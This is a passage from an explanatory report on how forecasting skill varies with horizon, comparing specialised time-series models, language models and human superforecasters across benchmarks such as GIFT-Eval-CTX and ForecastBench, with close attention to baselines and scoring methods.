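Two kinds of AI system are alternatives to these rules. Specialised time-series models are trained on a large collection of number series and can then forecast a new one without further training. General language models take the past values as text and generate the next ones. Their training covers far more about the world, but that may not help them extend a series of numbers. Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't show language models doing this more accurately than specialised ones. They cite an experiment in which removing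 the language model from several forecasting systems built around one either left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

### Forecasts from past values alone

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, tested both kinds of system on 10,000 windows from 20 datasets, including electricity use, traffic and solar power. Each window has past values followed by 30 to 900 values to forecast. The language models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in mid-2026.

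The score is each model's mean absolute scaled error divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. Both errors come from the same windows and the same horizon, so a score below 1 means the model beat the naive forecast, and a score of 0.85 means 15% skill. All the models in the table used only past values.

| Model | Short (30–60 steps) | Medium (480–600 steps) | Long (720–900 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
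| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| Moirai-2 (Salesforce) | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Toto-2 (Datadog) | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |

The four specialised models beat the seasonal naive forecast at every horizon, but by less as the horizon lengthens. Moirai-2's skill falls from 26% to 15%, and TimesFM-3's from 25% to 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol has 15% skill at short horizons but does slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast at longer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 barely beats the seasonal naive forecast at short horizons and does much worse than it at longer ones.

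The language models' instructions contained the past values and the number of steps to forecast, but no name, unit or date for the series, so the models had little chance to use background knowledge. For example, they couldn't adjust a forecast of electricity demand for a public holiday. The test therefore measures pure extrapolation, which is what the specialised models are designed to do.

A "long" horizon in this benchmark is also not always long in time. The 900-step forecasts reach only two and a half hours ahead, because their series have a value every ten seconds. For five-minute data, 720 steps is two and a half days. The daily series all count as "short" because their forecasts have 30 steps, even though those steps cover 30 days. The table therefore shows how errors grow with the number of values forecast, which isn't the same as how they grow with time.

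### Other reasons for the fall in skill

Liu and colleagues chose difficult windows, keeping only those on which every leading specialised model they tried had an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values. If a specialised model halves the naive error on easy windows but only matches it on hard ones, a test using only hard windows will show no skill. The specialised models are therefore probably better on ordinary series than the table suggests. The filter also favoured the language models because it ignored their errors, but they still forecast less accurately than the specialised models.

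The amount of history also changes with the horizon. To save on computing costs, the benchmark limits the past values to ten times the horizon for short forecasts, five times for medium ones and three times for long ones. With hourly data, a 48-hour forecast comes with 20 days of history, a 480-hour forecast with 100 days and a 720-hour forecast with 90 days. The long forecast therefore covers a period 50% longer than the medium one, with 10% less history. The limit barely affects the seasonal naive forecast, which needs only the last cycle, but it may hurt a model that learns a slow pattern from the series. To isolate the effect of the horizon, an evaluator would have to supply the same history for every forecast length.

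The language models also often produced the wrong number of values. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the requested number in only 39% of medium forecasts and 41% of long ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2% and 1%. Liu and colleagues cut the forecasts that were too long and padded those that were too short. A miscount can cause errors well before the end of a forecast. If a model skips three values early in an hourly series, every later peak comes three hours too soon. Some of the language models' poor results beyond short horizons therefore reflect difficulty writing long lists, which a model with access to a forecasting program would not have.

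The mix of series also differs between columns, because six of the 20 datasets appear only at short horizons. The benchmark averages over 78 groups of windows with equal weight, although one group has only a single window. Differences of one or two hundredths between the specialised models mean little, but the gap between them and the language models is much larger.

### Forecasts with help from the actual future

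In a second round, Liu and colleagues gave the language models "structured effects", which describe what happens during the forecast period. AI agents wrote these descriptions after looking at the actual future values. The descriptions include the exact highest and lowest values and the timing and size of sudden jumps, and they focus on stretches that the specialised models had forecast wrongly.

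With this help, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score improved from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781. Salesforce's MoiraiAgent, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edits a Moirai-2 forecast by writing code, scored 0.497. These scores measure how well a model can turn a correct description into numbers, rather than foresight, because the models were told part of the answer. That ability is useful when an engineer knows that a road will close next week, but the engineer wouldn't know the exact peak in traffic that follows.

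Even when given the correct range, Claude Opus 4.8 still did 8% worse than the seasonal naive forecast at medium horizons and 15% worse at long ones. The descriptions helped most when a series moved to a lasting new level. For those windows, descriptions of the sudden changes alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by two thirds. The descriptions helped least when a repeating pattern changed, where the model has to adjust many cycles consistently.

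One electricity series shows a weakness in the score. Moirai-2's forecast faded into a nearly flat line. MoiraiAgent was given the information that the daily swings would continue and kept them in its forecast, but the error rose from 0.933 to 1.052. As with blurred weather forecasts, a flat line can score better than realistic swings that come slightly too early, even though it is useless for planning around peaks.

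### Language models and economic releases

Language models should have a better chance when useful information lies outside the series. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models web search and asked them every hour to estimate 16 US economic figures, such as inflation, new jobs and house sales, before their official publication. Economists call such estimates nowcasts because the period they describe is over or nearly over, although agencies publish the figures weeks later. The horizon here is the time left until publication, which ranged from weeks to less than an hour. The test covered releases from December 2025 to May 2026, and the models made every forecast before the release, so they could not have memorised the answer.

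The main reference is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The other is auto-ARIMA, a program that uses each series' past values to choose an ARIMA equation for it.

Zhao and colleagues wanted one score for 16 figures with different units, so they weighted each by its effect on share prices. They first take the gap between a model's forecast and the consensus, measured in units of the usual surprise for that figure. They multiply it by the typical reaction of US share prices to such a surprise between 2010 and 2025, which gives a predicted price move. Then they compare this with the actual move from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after. The consensus, by definition, predicts no surprise and so no move. If C is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and M the sum for the model, then

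score = (C − M) ÷ (C + M)

A score of 0 means the model tied with the consensus. A score of s equals an ordinary skill score of 2s ÷ (1 + s), so when s is small, it is about half the ordinary skill score. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the forecast figures, so even a perfect forecast of every figure would score less than 1.

The table shows how the scores depend on which forecast is used. The first column uses the last forecast before each release. The second gives the average score of the last five forecasts, which go back about six hours. The third uses the median forecast from the day before.

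| Forecaster | Last forecast | Last five forecasts | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 |
| Auto-ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.119 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 |

GPT-5's last forecast had a skill of 0.8% against the consensus, which is a tie. Auto-ARIMA's error was 27% larger than the consensus's. With forecasts made a day earlier, Qwen3-235B replaced GPT-5 in first place, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below auto-ARIMA.

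This change in ranking is weak evidence about how skill varies with horizon. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall appears in the second column, within hours of the release, when little new information can have arrived. Qwen3-235B gets worse over those hours and then better a day out. Both patterns look more like forecasts that vary from one hour to the next than like skill that declines with horizon. The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B is also well within the error bars. Consumer inflation and a survey of manufacturers make up 61% of the weight, so the ranking depends heavily on about ten releases.

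Forecasts of individual figures give clearer signs that timing matters. In early April 2026, GPT-5 put annual inflation for March at about 2.7%. Its estimate rose to about 3% on 8 April, a day when an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks and the Federal Reserve's minutes warned of inflation risks. Two days later the official figure came out at 3.3%. The error in the forecast from a week before the release was about twice the error in the 8 April forecast. For industrial production and the manufacturers' survey, the models' errors also started large and fell sharply as the release approached.

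#### The missing persistence baseline

The comparison with auto-ARIMA makes the language models look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues fit the ARIMA equation at the start of each forecasting window and never update it, while the language models can read weeks of later news. A language model's lead over auto-ARIMA therefore reflects newer information as well as better forecasting.

The test also has no persistence baseline, which would predict that each value equals the previous one. Last month's unemployment rate is a good guess for this month's, and a flexible ARIMA equation can do worse than that by fitting noise. A model that beats auto-ARIMA therefore might not beat persistence.

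The consensus is a much stronger baseline, and the models' forecasts were not copies of it. Their median distance from the consensus was about half the size of a typical surprise two weeks before the release, and only slightly less in the last six hours. But averaged over the four language models, the forecasts improved on the consensus for only four of the 16 figures, and inflation and retail sales accounted for most of the shortfall.

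A follow-up test in July and August 2026 suggests one reason. A forecast that departs from the consensus has a smaller error than the consensus only if it departs in the right direction and by less than twice the surprise, which is the gap between the official figure and the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone departed by 0.97 units on average, while the surprises averaged 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. It scored −0.080. When a team of three agents based on the same model checked each other's work, the average departure fell to 0.26, the direction was right 54% of the time, and the score rose to +0.020. Two months of releases are too few to establish that the team can beat economists, but the smaller departures probably helped, for the same reason that mixing persistence with the base rate beat persistence alone in the drought example.

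### Predicting AI benchmark results

Scores on AI benchmarks are a numerical series too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tests how well a model's past scores predict its score on newer questions. The study took 12 datasets with dated questions, such as patents with their grant dates, computed the accuracy of 19 open models for each year or month, and then forecast each model's score in the next period. It doesn't measure how fast new AI models improve, because the models stay fixed and only the questions get newer.

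The usual practice is to pool all questions regardless of date, which amounts to forecasting the historical mean. The table gives the average error on a 100-point scale.

| Method | One year ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

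Persistence has 35% less error than the historical mean for yearly forecasts and 20% less for monthly ones. It also beats ARIMA on the yearly data, which is a reason to include it in the economic test. The gain is probably smaller on monthly data because a month has fewer questions than a year, which makes its score noisier. Persistence copies all of that noise into the forecast. Exponential smoothing, a formula from the 1950s, removes much of the noise by averaging past scores, with less weight on older ones.

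Chronos-2, Amazon's specialised model, has the lowest error in both columns, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. On monthly data, its skill is 38% against the historical mean, 23% against persistence and only 3% against exponential smoothing. Reporting only the first figure would obscure the fact that exponential smoothing, a one-line formula, is almost as accurate as this large neural network. On yearly data, Chronos-2 is 3% better than persistence.

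The forecasts in the table all look one period ahead. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Thomas and colleagues also measured how much the error grows when an older score is used as the forecast. The average error was 8.2 points with a score from one month earlier and 18.7 points with one from twelve months earlier. Persistence was the best method on that benchmark for forecasts one month ahead, slightly better than Chronos-2, and its error was 45% lower than the historical mean's.

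Lower error didn't always lead to better decisions. On the monthly data, persistence had lower error than the historical mean but was worse at picking the best model from a shortlist. Most of its advantage came from predicting errors that all 19 models share, for example because one month's questions are unusually hard. Predicting a hard month correctly improves the forecast for every model but doesn't help identify the better ones. When Thomas and colleagues removed the shared part, persistence's monthly advantage shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept a 23% advantage.

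### Deaths in armed conflict

Unlike benchmark scores, which move by a few points a year, deaths in war can stay at zero for years and then reach thousands in a month, so a forecast needs to give a range of possibilities. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) asked research teams for such forecasts in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. The teams had to predict the number of battle-related deaths in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, before any outcomes were known (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams predicted the change in deaths, for which the obvious baseline is "no change".

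The challenge scores forecasts with the CRPS, and also with the logarithmic score (under the name "ignorance score") and an interval score, which penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. Two simple baselines use recent history. Persistence repeats the latest month's count, and the other baseline treats the counts from the last twelve months as twelve equally likely outcomes.

Suppose a country had no deaths in eight of the last twelve months and 30 deaths in each of the other four, scattered at random. If the next month is drawn from the same pattern, the expected CRPS is 13.3 deaths for persistence and 6.7 for the twelve-month spread. The ratio is always two to one when months are independent, because the CRPS of a correct distribution is half the average distance between two random draws from it. In real wars, months with many deaths tend to cluster, which helps persistence,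 especially at short horizons. A machine-learning model that beats persistence a year ahead may therefore have learned only how much the death toll usually varies, so it should also have to beat the twelve-month spread.

In the example, the twelve-month spread gives no probability to 12 deaths, so an evaluator has to smooth it before using the logarithmic score. The CRPS doesn't require smoothing, but it is measured in deaths, so the largest wars dominate the average.

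Even twelve months of results give only a rough idea of how skill changes with horizon. A reliable skill curve would need forecasts from several starting dates, so that the effect of a single ceasefire isn't mistaken for an effect of the horizon. It would also need to cover both periods when wars began and periods when they continued.

### Electricity price spikes

The choice of base rate is especially important for rare events. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, estimated the probability that a price spike would begin in Australia's electricity market within the next hour or the next 24 hours. A spike begins when the five-minute price passes 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour after at least 15 minutes at or below that level. A machine-learning model built from decision trees makes the forecasts, and a language model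 only converts the market operator's notices into inputs.

The table shows the results of the version without notices in two periods.

| Period | Horizon | Forecasts followed by a spike | Brier score | Skill against the hindsight base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 – July 2024 | 1 hour | 0.99% | 0.0083 | 16% |
| July 2022 – July 2024 | 24 hours | 14.0% | 0.1042 | 14% |
| August – October 2026 | 1 hour | 0.07% | 0.0007 | −10% |
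| August – October 2026 | 24 hours | 1.6% | 0.0171 | −11% |

In the first period, skill is almost the same at both horizons, although the event is fourteen times as common over 24 hours. In the second period, spikes were much rarer, and the model's forecasts reflected only part of the drop, so its 24-hour probabilities were on average 2.6 times too high. Those forecasts have 35% skill against the base rate known in advance, the 12% frequency in the training data, which would have scored about 0.026.

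The second period had only five spikes, on three days. Lin and colleagues made a forecast every 15 minutes, so each spike counts as 96 positive cases at the 24-hour horizon, and all 480 positive cases in the test come from these five spikes.

The notices added little at either horizon. In the first period, they made the one-hour Brier score 0.7% worse. They improved the 24-hour score by 1.7% over a comparable model without text, but simple keyword rules applied to the same notices improved it by 1.5%. In the second period, the 24-hour improvement was 0.4%, with a 95% interval from −9.7% to 1.4%.

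## ForecastBench: horizons from one week to ten years

The electricity study covered one kind of event at two short horizons. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since July 2024, covers hundreds of different events in every round, at horizons of up to ten years. The institute says ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Much of the public argument about whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is therefore about its leaderboard.

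### From question to leaderboard

ForecastBench starts a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, post from October 2025). Half come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For each of these market questions, a forecaster gives one probability that the event will happen.

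Software generates the other 250 questions from public data series, using fixed templates. The sources are Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the statistical databases DBnomics and FRED, and ACLED, which counts protests, riots and other political violence. One question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual.

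For each data-series question, the forecaster gives a separate probability for each of up to eight horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days. A full set of answers has 2,000 probabilities, 250 at each horizon. The same questions appear at every horizon, so the topics don't vary with horizon the way they did on PredictionBook. But all the forecasts in a round have the same starting date, so a model's knowledge gap grows with the horizon.

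The software picks the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and shows models the value of the series on the selection date. A model that can't look up anything newer therefore answers a "7-day" question using a value from 17 days before the outcome. The extra ten days hardly matter at a one-year horizon, so this handicap makes such models look relatively worse at short horizons.

Every night, the software scores the forecasts whose outcome dates have passed. It uses the latest version of each data series, so a later revision can change an outcome. The overall score is the plain average of the data-series score and the market score, however many questions each contains. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 521 resolved data-series forecasts and 57 resolved market questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the public data, so each market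 question counted about nine times as much as a data-series forecast.

### The horizons with results so far

By early December 2026, five of the eight horizons had produced outcomes. The table gives the outcome dates for the first round, whose forecasts were due on 21 July 2024. It also gives Brier scores by horizon from the benchmark's original paper, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports scores by horizon only for the median superforecaster and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best language model on the questions that people also answered.

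| Horizon | First outcome date | Forecasts scored | Superforecasters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 July 2024 | 106 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| 30 days | 20 August 2024 | 112 | 0.121 | 0.163 |
| 90 days | 19 October 2024 | 110 | 0.172 | 0.151 |
| 180 days | 17 January 2025 | 169 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 365 days | 21 July 2025 | Not in the paper | – | – |
| 1,095 days | 21 July 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
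| 1,825 days | 20 July 2029 | Not yet due | – | – |
| 3,650 days | 19 July 2034 | Not yet due | – | – |

Later rounds have added many more outcomes. Dominus counted 33 rounds in the public files in August 2026, which could supply at most 8,250 data-series questions at seven days. There are fewer at longer horizons, because only rounds up to early June 2026 can have 180-day outcomes by now, and only rounds up to early December 2025 can have one-year outcomes. The leaderboard shows data-series, market and overall scores but doesn't separate them by horizon. There is therefore no published curve of skill by horizon for any recent model, though anyone could compute one from the public forecast files.

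Producing the three-year results may also require more funding. Karger and colleagues had funding to maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027, and the first three-year outcomes are due on 21 July 2027.

Superforecasters beat Claude at every horizon in the table except 90 days. The paper gives no error bars for these differences. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with about 110 questions would be 0.019, and only the 30-day gap of 0.042 would be distinguishable from noise. The table therefore can't show whether the human lead grew or shrank as the horizon lengthened. The 180-day row has 169 forecasts, but people answered only about 110 data-series questions, so the row appears to include most of the market questions and isn't quite comparable with the others.

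#### A weak baseline

The paper's only simple baseline is the "Imputed Forecaster", which assigns 50% to every data-series question and repeats the crowd's forecast on every market question. Measured against a constant 50%, the superforecasters' skill was 70% at seven days, 52% at 30 days and 31% at 90 days. Claude's was 63%, 35% and 40%. A constant 50% is a poor baseline for many of the questions, so these figures don't reliably show how skill changes with horizon. For example, a persistence forecast would give a swimmer who holds a world record today a high chance of still holding it next month.

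The original version of the benchmark had an even weaker reference. That version included 500 combination questions, which paired two events and required a probability for each of the four possible results (both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does). The Imputed Forecaster gave each result 50%, which adds up to 200%. Giving each result 25% requires no more knowledge and scores 0.1875 instead of 0.25.

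The right baseline also changes with the horizon. One question in the first round was whether the French town of Abbeville would be warmer on the outcome date than on 21 July 2024. A week ahead, the answer depends largely on whether 21 July was unusually warm. At 180 days, the outcome date is in January, so the answer is almost certainly no. At all four longer horizons, the outcome date is in late July, so the question is hard again. Such seasonal questions may partly explain why both forecasters scored better at 180 days than at 90.

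The same problem develops more slowly with share prices. Suppose an index has an average yearly return of 7% with a standard deviation of 16%, and its returns follow a bell curve. The chance that the index will have risen is 52% after a week, 67% after a year and 92% after ten years. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies has almost no skill relative to a constant 50% forecast at one week, but 11% skill at one year and 69% at ten years. When ForecastBench's long-range questions resolve, forecasters could look better at ten years than at one week just because stocks tend to rise. Scoring a base rate for each template at each horizon would show how much of their accuracy came from this tendency.

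### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The original leaderboard used plain Brier scores, which were fair as long as everyone answered the same questions. As models came and went, that stopped being true, and the institute switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For data-series questions, it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. In its simplest form, this is

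bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + error

where bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's squared error on question j, αᵢ is a constant for the forecaster and γⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The model estimates all these constants together from everyone's forecasts. A forecaster's adjusted score depends on the average of bᵢⱼ − γⱼ. If one set of questions has an average difficulty of 0.05 and another 0.20, someone who scores 0.04 on the easy set gets −0.01 and someone who scores 0.15 on the hard set gets −0.05. The forecaster with the hard questions ranks higher despite a much worse raw score.

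Recent models and superforecasters have not forecast any of the same questions, so comparing them requires a chain of older models. Suppose superforecasters beat model A by 0.020 on the 2024 questions, model B beats A by 0.010 on the 2025 questions, and model C beats B by 0.012 in 2026. Model C's estimated lead over the superforecasters is then 0.002. If each of the three differences has an independent standard error of 0.008, that lead has a standard error of 0.014, seven times its size.

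The chain also relies on each model's skill staying constant over time. A model without access to news falls further behind current events, so model A may forecast worse in 2025 than it did in 2024. That would make B's lead over A too large, and C's lead over A as well. ForecastBench reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but a model can lose accuracy within that year.

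For market questions, the main leaderboard uses a simpler measure of difficulty, the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is the gap between the forecaster's error and the market price's, so a model can do respectably by copying the price. The institute tested the whole method on simulated data. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

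Dominus also found that, on real market questions, the adjustment slightly favours forecasters with many hard questions. When the market's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions improved their score by only 0.0006.

#### The 50-day wait

Nobody has published a similar check for horizons, where the problem could be larger. The fixed effects model assumes that the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question. If an AI system beats superforecasters by 0.02 at one week and trails them by 0.02 at one year, its rank depends on which horizons have resolved, even after correcting for average difficulty.

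New systems are scored almost entirely at short horizons. The institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard, because its analysis found that a reliable estimate needs about that much data. By then, a system that enters every two weeks has four rounds of 7-day outcomes, two rounds of 30-day outcomes and none at longer horizons. Even after a year, 59% of its resolved data-series forecasts would be for 7 or 30 days. The superforecasters' 521 forecasts are spread over all five horizons, with roughly 100 at each.

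The institute also has a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data-series questions and adds a system once at least 225 of its forecasts have resolved. That typically happens about ten days after the system's first submission, when only the 7-day outcomes are available.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute began to publish its scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

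Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always says 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 0. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes about 70.7. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 70.7% to every event that happened and 29.3% to every event that didn't. It doesn't mean the forecaster was right 70.7% of the time.

Because of the square root, lowering the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 points to the index, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. The square root also makes the index improper, because for a single question the index equals 100 × (1 − |p − x|), which depends only on the absolute error. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. The flaw matters little in practice, because the institute averages the Brier scores before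 taking the root, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In an example Kučinskas and colleagues give with ten independent questions, the best strategy was to report probabilities very close to one's true beliefs.

A bigger problem is that the index can change even when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts. On their 57 resolved market questions, they had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to return this to a familiar scale. That average rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.0769 in August, which worsened the superforecasters' score to 0.0596.

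Percentage comparisons on this scale are therefore unreliable, and the gap in adjusted Brier scores is the better number to quote. In April 2026, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, calculated in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, the same gap of 0.020 would be 33%.

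### From a human lead to parity

The human forecasts all come from July 2024. The institute recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, who each answered at least 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. It then used each group's median forecast. In the paper's first results, which cover horizons up to 180 days, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 when given the market prices and 0.136 without them.

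By October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 ranked as high as it did partly because it nearly copied the market prices in its instructions. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

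In March 2026 the superforecasters led 0.086 to 0.103, and the projected date had moved to March 2027. Switching to the Brier Index moved it to May 2027, because a trend that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

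Parity came sooner than any of these central estimates. AI systems matched superforecasters on data-series questions in May 2026, and on 29 June a system from Cassi AI passed them on market questions. It uses several language models to search for information and make forecasts, and another to combine their reasoning. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

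#### What the p-value leaves open

A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker evidence of equal skill than a narrow interval around zero. In Dominus's August figures for market questions, Cassi is 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the evaluator can't pair their scores. Based on Dominus's separate intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, so Cassi could be anywhere from 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. For comparison, GPT-4.5's deficit in October 2025 was 0.020.

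The horizons don't match either. Cassi's entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, which was the due date of a round, and 29 June was 50 days later. If the May round was its first, its data-series score at the time of the July announcement contained only 7-day and 30-day forecasts. The announcement is good evidence that AI has caught up at horizons of up to about a month, but much weaker evidence about six months or a year, and no evidence about longer horizons.

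### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment replied in July 2026 with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the institute compares constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch, who leads the company, quotes the institute as confirming that newer models and superforecasters have not forecast any of the same questions. He proposes a new contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasts looking valuable, although it is also building AI forecasting tools. Its proposed contest is still the right test, because it would restore the benefits of pairing and remove the need to compare the two sides through a chain of intermediate models.

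The company also says that the study put superforecasters at a disadvantage because they worked mostly alone and did little updating. In April it made the stronger claim that they did not work in teams, which the paper contradicts. About halfway through the nine days, superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and revise their answers. But each question had only about eight forecasters on average, and some had three, while Good Judgment says its clients usually get 16 or more. Neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems could update in the following weeks, because every forecast on the benchmark is final once the round closes.

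A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of several superforecasters favours the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its typical member. This objection applies more strongly to GPT-4.5 than to Cassi, which is itself an ensemble.

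Good Judgment objects that the resolved questions are mostly short-range and rich in data, where AI has an advantage. The calculations above support the claim about short horizons for new AI systems, but not for the superforecasters, whose resolved data-series forecasts are spread evenly from a week to a year. The 2024 results fit the claim about data. Superforecasters led Claude, run without market prices, by 0.020 on data-series questions and by 0.059 on market questions. The templates have also been public since 2024, so developers can tune their systems to them. Cassi's result on market questions weakens the objection, though Good Judgment replies that some market questions are data questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

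Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters in the institute's survey had a different worry, that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. By August 2026, 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions. If 20 equally good systems each had an independent error of 0.009, about the size of Cassi's, the top one would on average look 0.017 better than it was. Real systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Still, early leads have sometimes faded. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was in April. By July, 17 submissions were above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck.

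Good Judgment cites, as outside evidence, a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did no better or worse than the market. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. At 92%, the market's Brier score was 0.006, so the superforecasters gained very little from being certain. The central bank has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers very few decisions.

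The institute's own caveats overlap with much of this criticism. It says the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, the results may shift as more questions resolve, and the wide confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, says he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a commercial interest on the other side.

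### The autumn 2026 update

In July the institute announced a new superforecaster round, updated data-series questions and a new type called quantile questions, all for autumn 2026. No results from the superforecaster round or the quantile questions had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He had recently talked to people at the institute, but his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July announcement.

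A quantile question requires a number instead of a probability, such as the value that next week's change in Apple's share price has a 5% chance of exceeding. A yes-or-no question about whether the price will rise can't distinguish a forecaster who expects a range of 2% from one who expects 20%. With quantiles at all eight horizons, an evaluator could check whether a forecaster's ranges widen at the right rate as the horizon lengthens, and score them against the range of past changes over the same number of days.

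## Questions from prediction markets, scored against base rates and prices

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, so an evaluator can compare an AI's forecasts on them with either a base rate or the market price. Whether the same forecasts appear skilful can depend on which baseline the evaluator chooses.

### Against a constant base rate

The four Claude models in Li and colleagues' Polymarket test had a skill of 11% to 15% against a constant base rate on the later questions. They had no search tool and their only input was the wording of each question, so they evidently contained useful information about the topics.

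That base rate was a single number for all topics, calculated from the test questions. Its Brier score of 0.216 means the rarer answer was right on about 32% of the questions, but that share probably differs between topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. If "yes" was right on only 14% of the weather questions, always forecasting 14% would have scored 0.120, slightly better than the model. Comparing the model with a separate base rate for each topic would show how much of the 11% to 15% comes from knowing that some kinds of event are rare.

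The four Claude models' similar results are also weaker confirmation than they seem. Across all six models in the study, squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62, so the models mostly failed on the same questions.

The study can't show how skill changes with horizon because the models weren't given a date for each forecast, so the forecasts have no horizon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no price baseline. To add one, they would have to choose a date for each question, because the price a month before the outcome is much easier to beat than the price an hour before.

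### Against the market price

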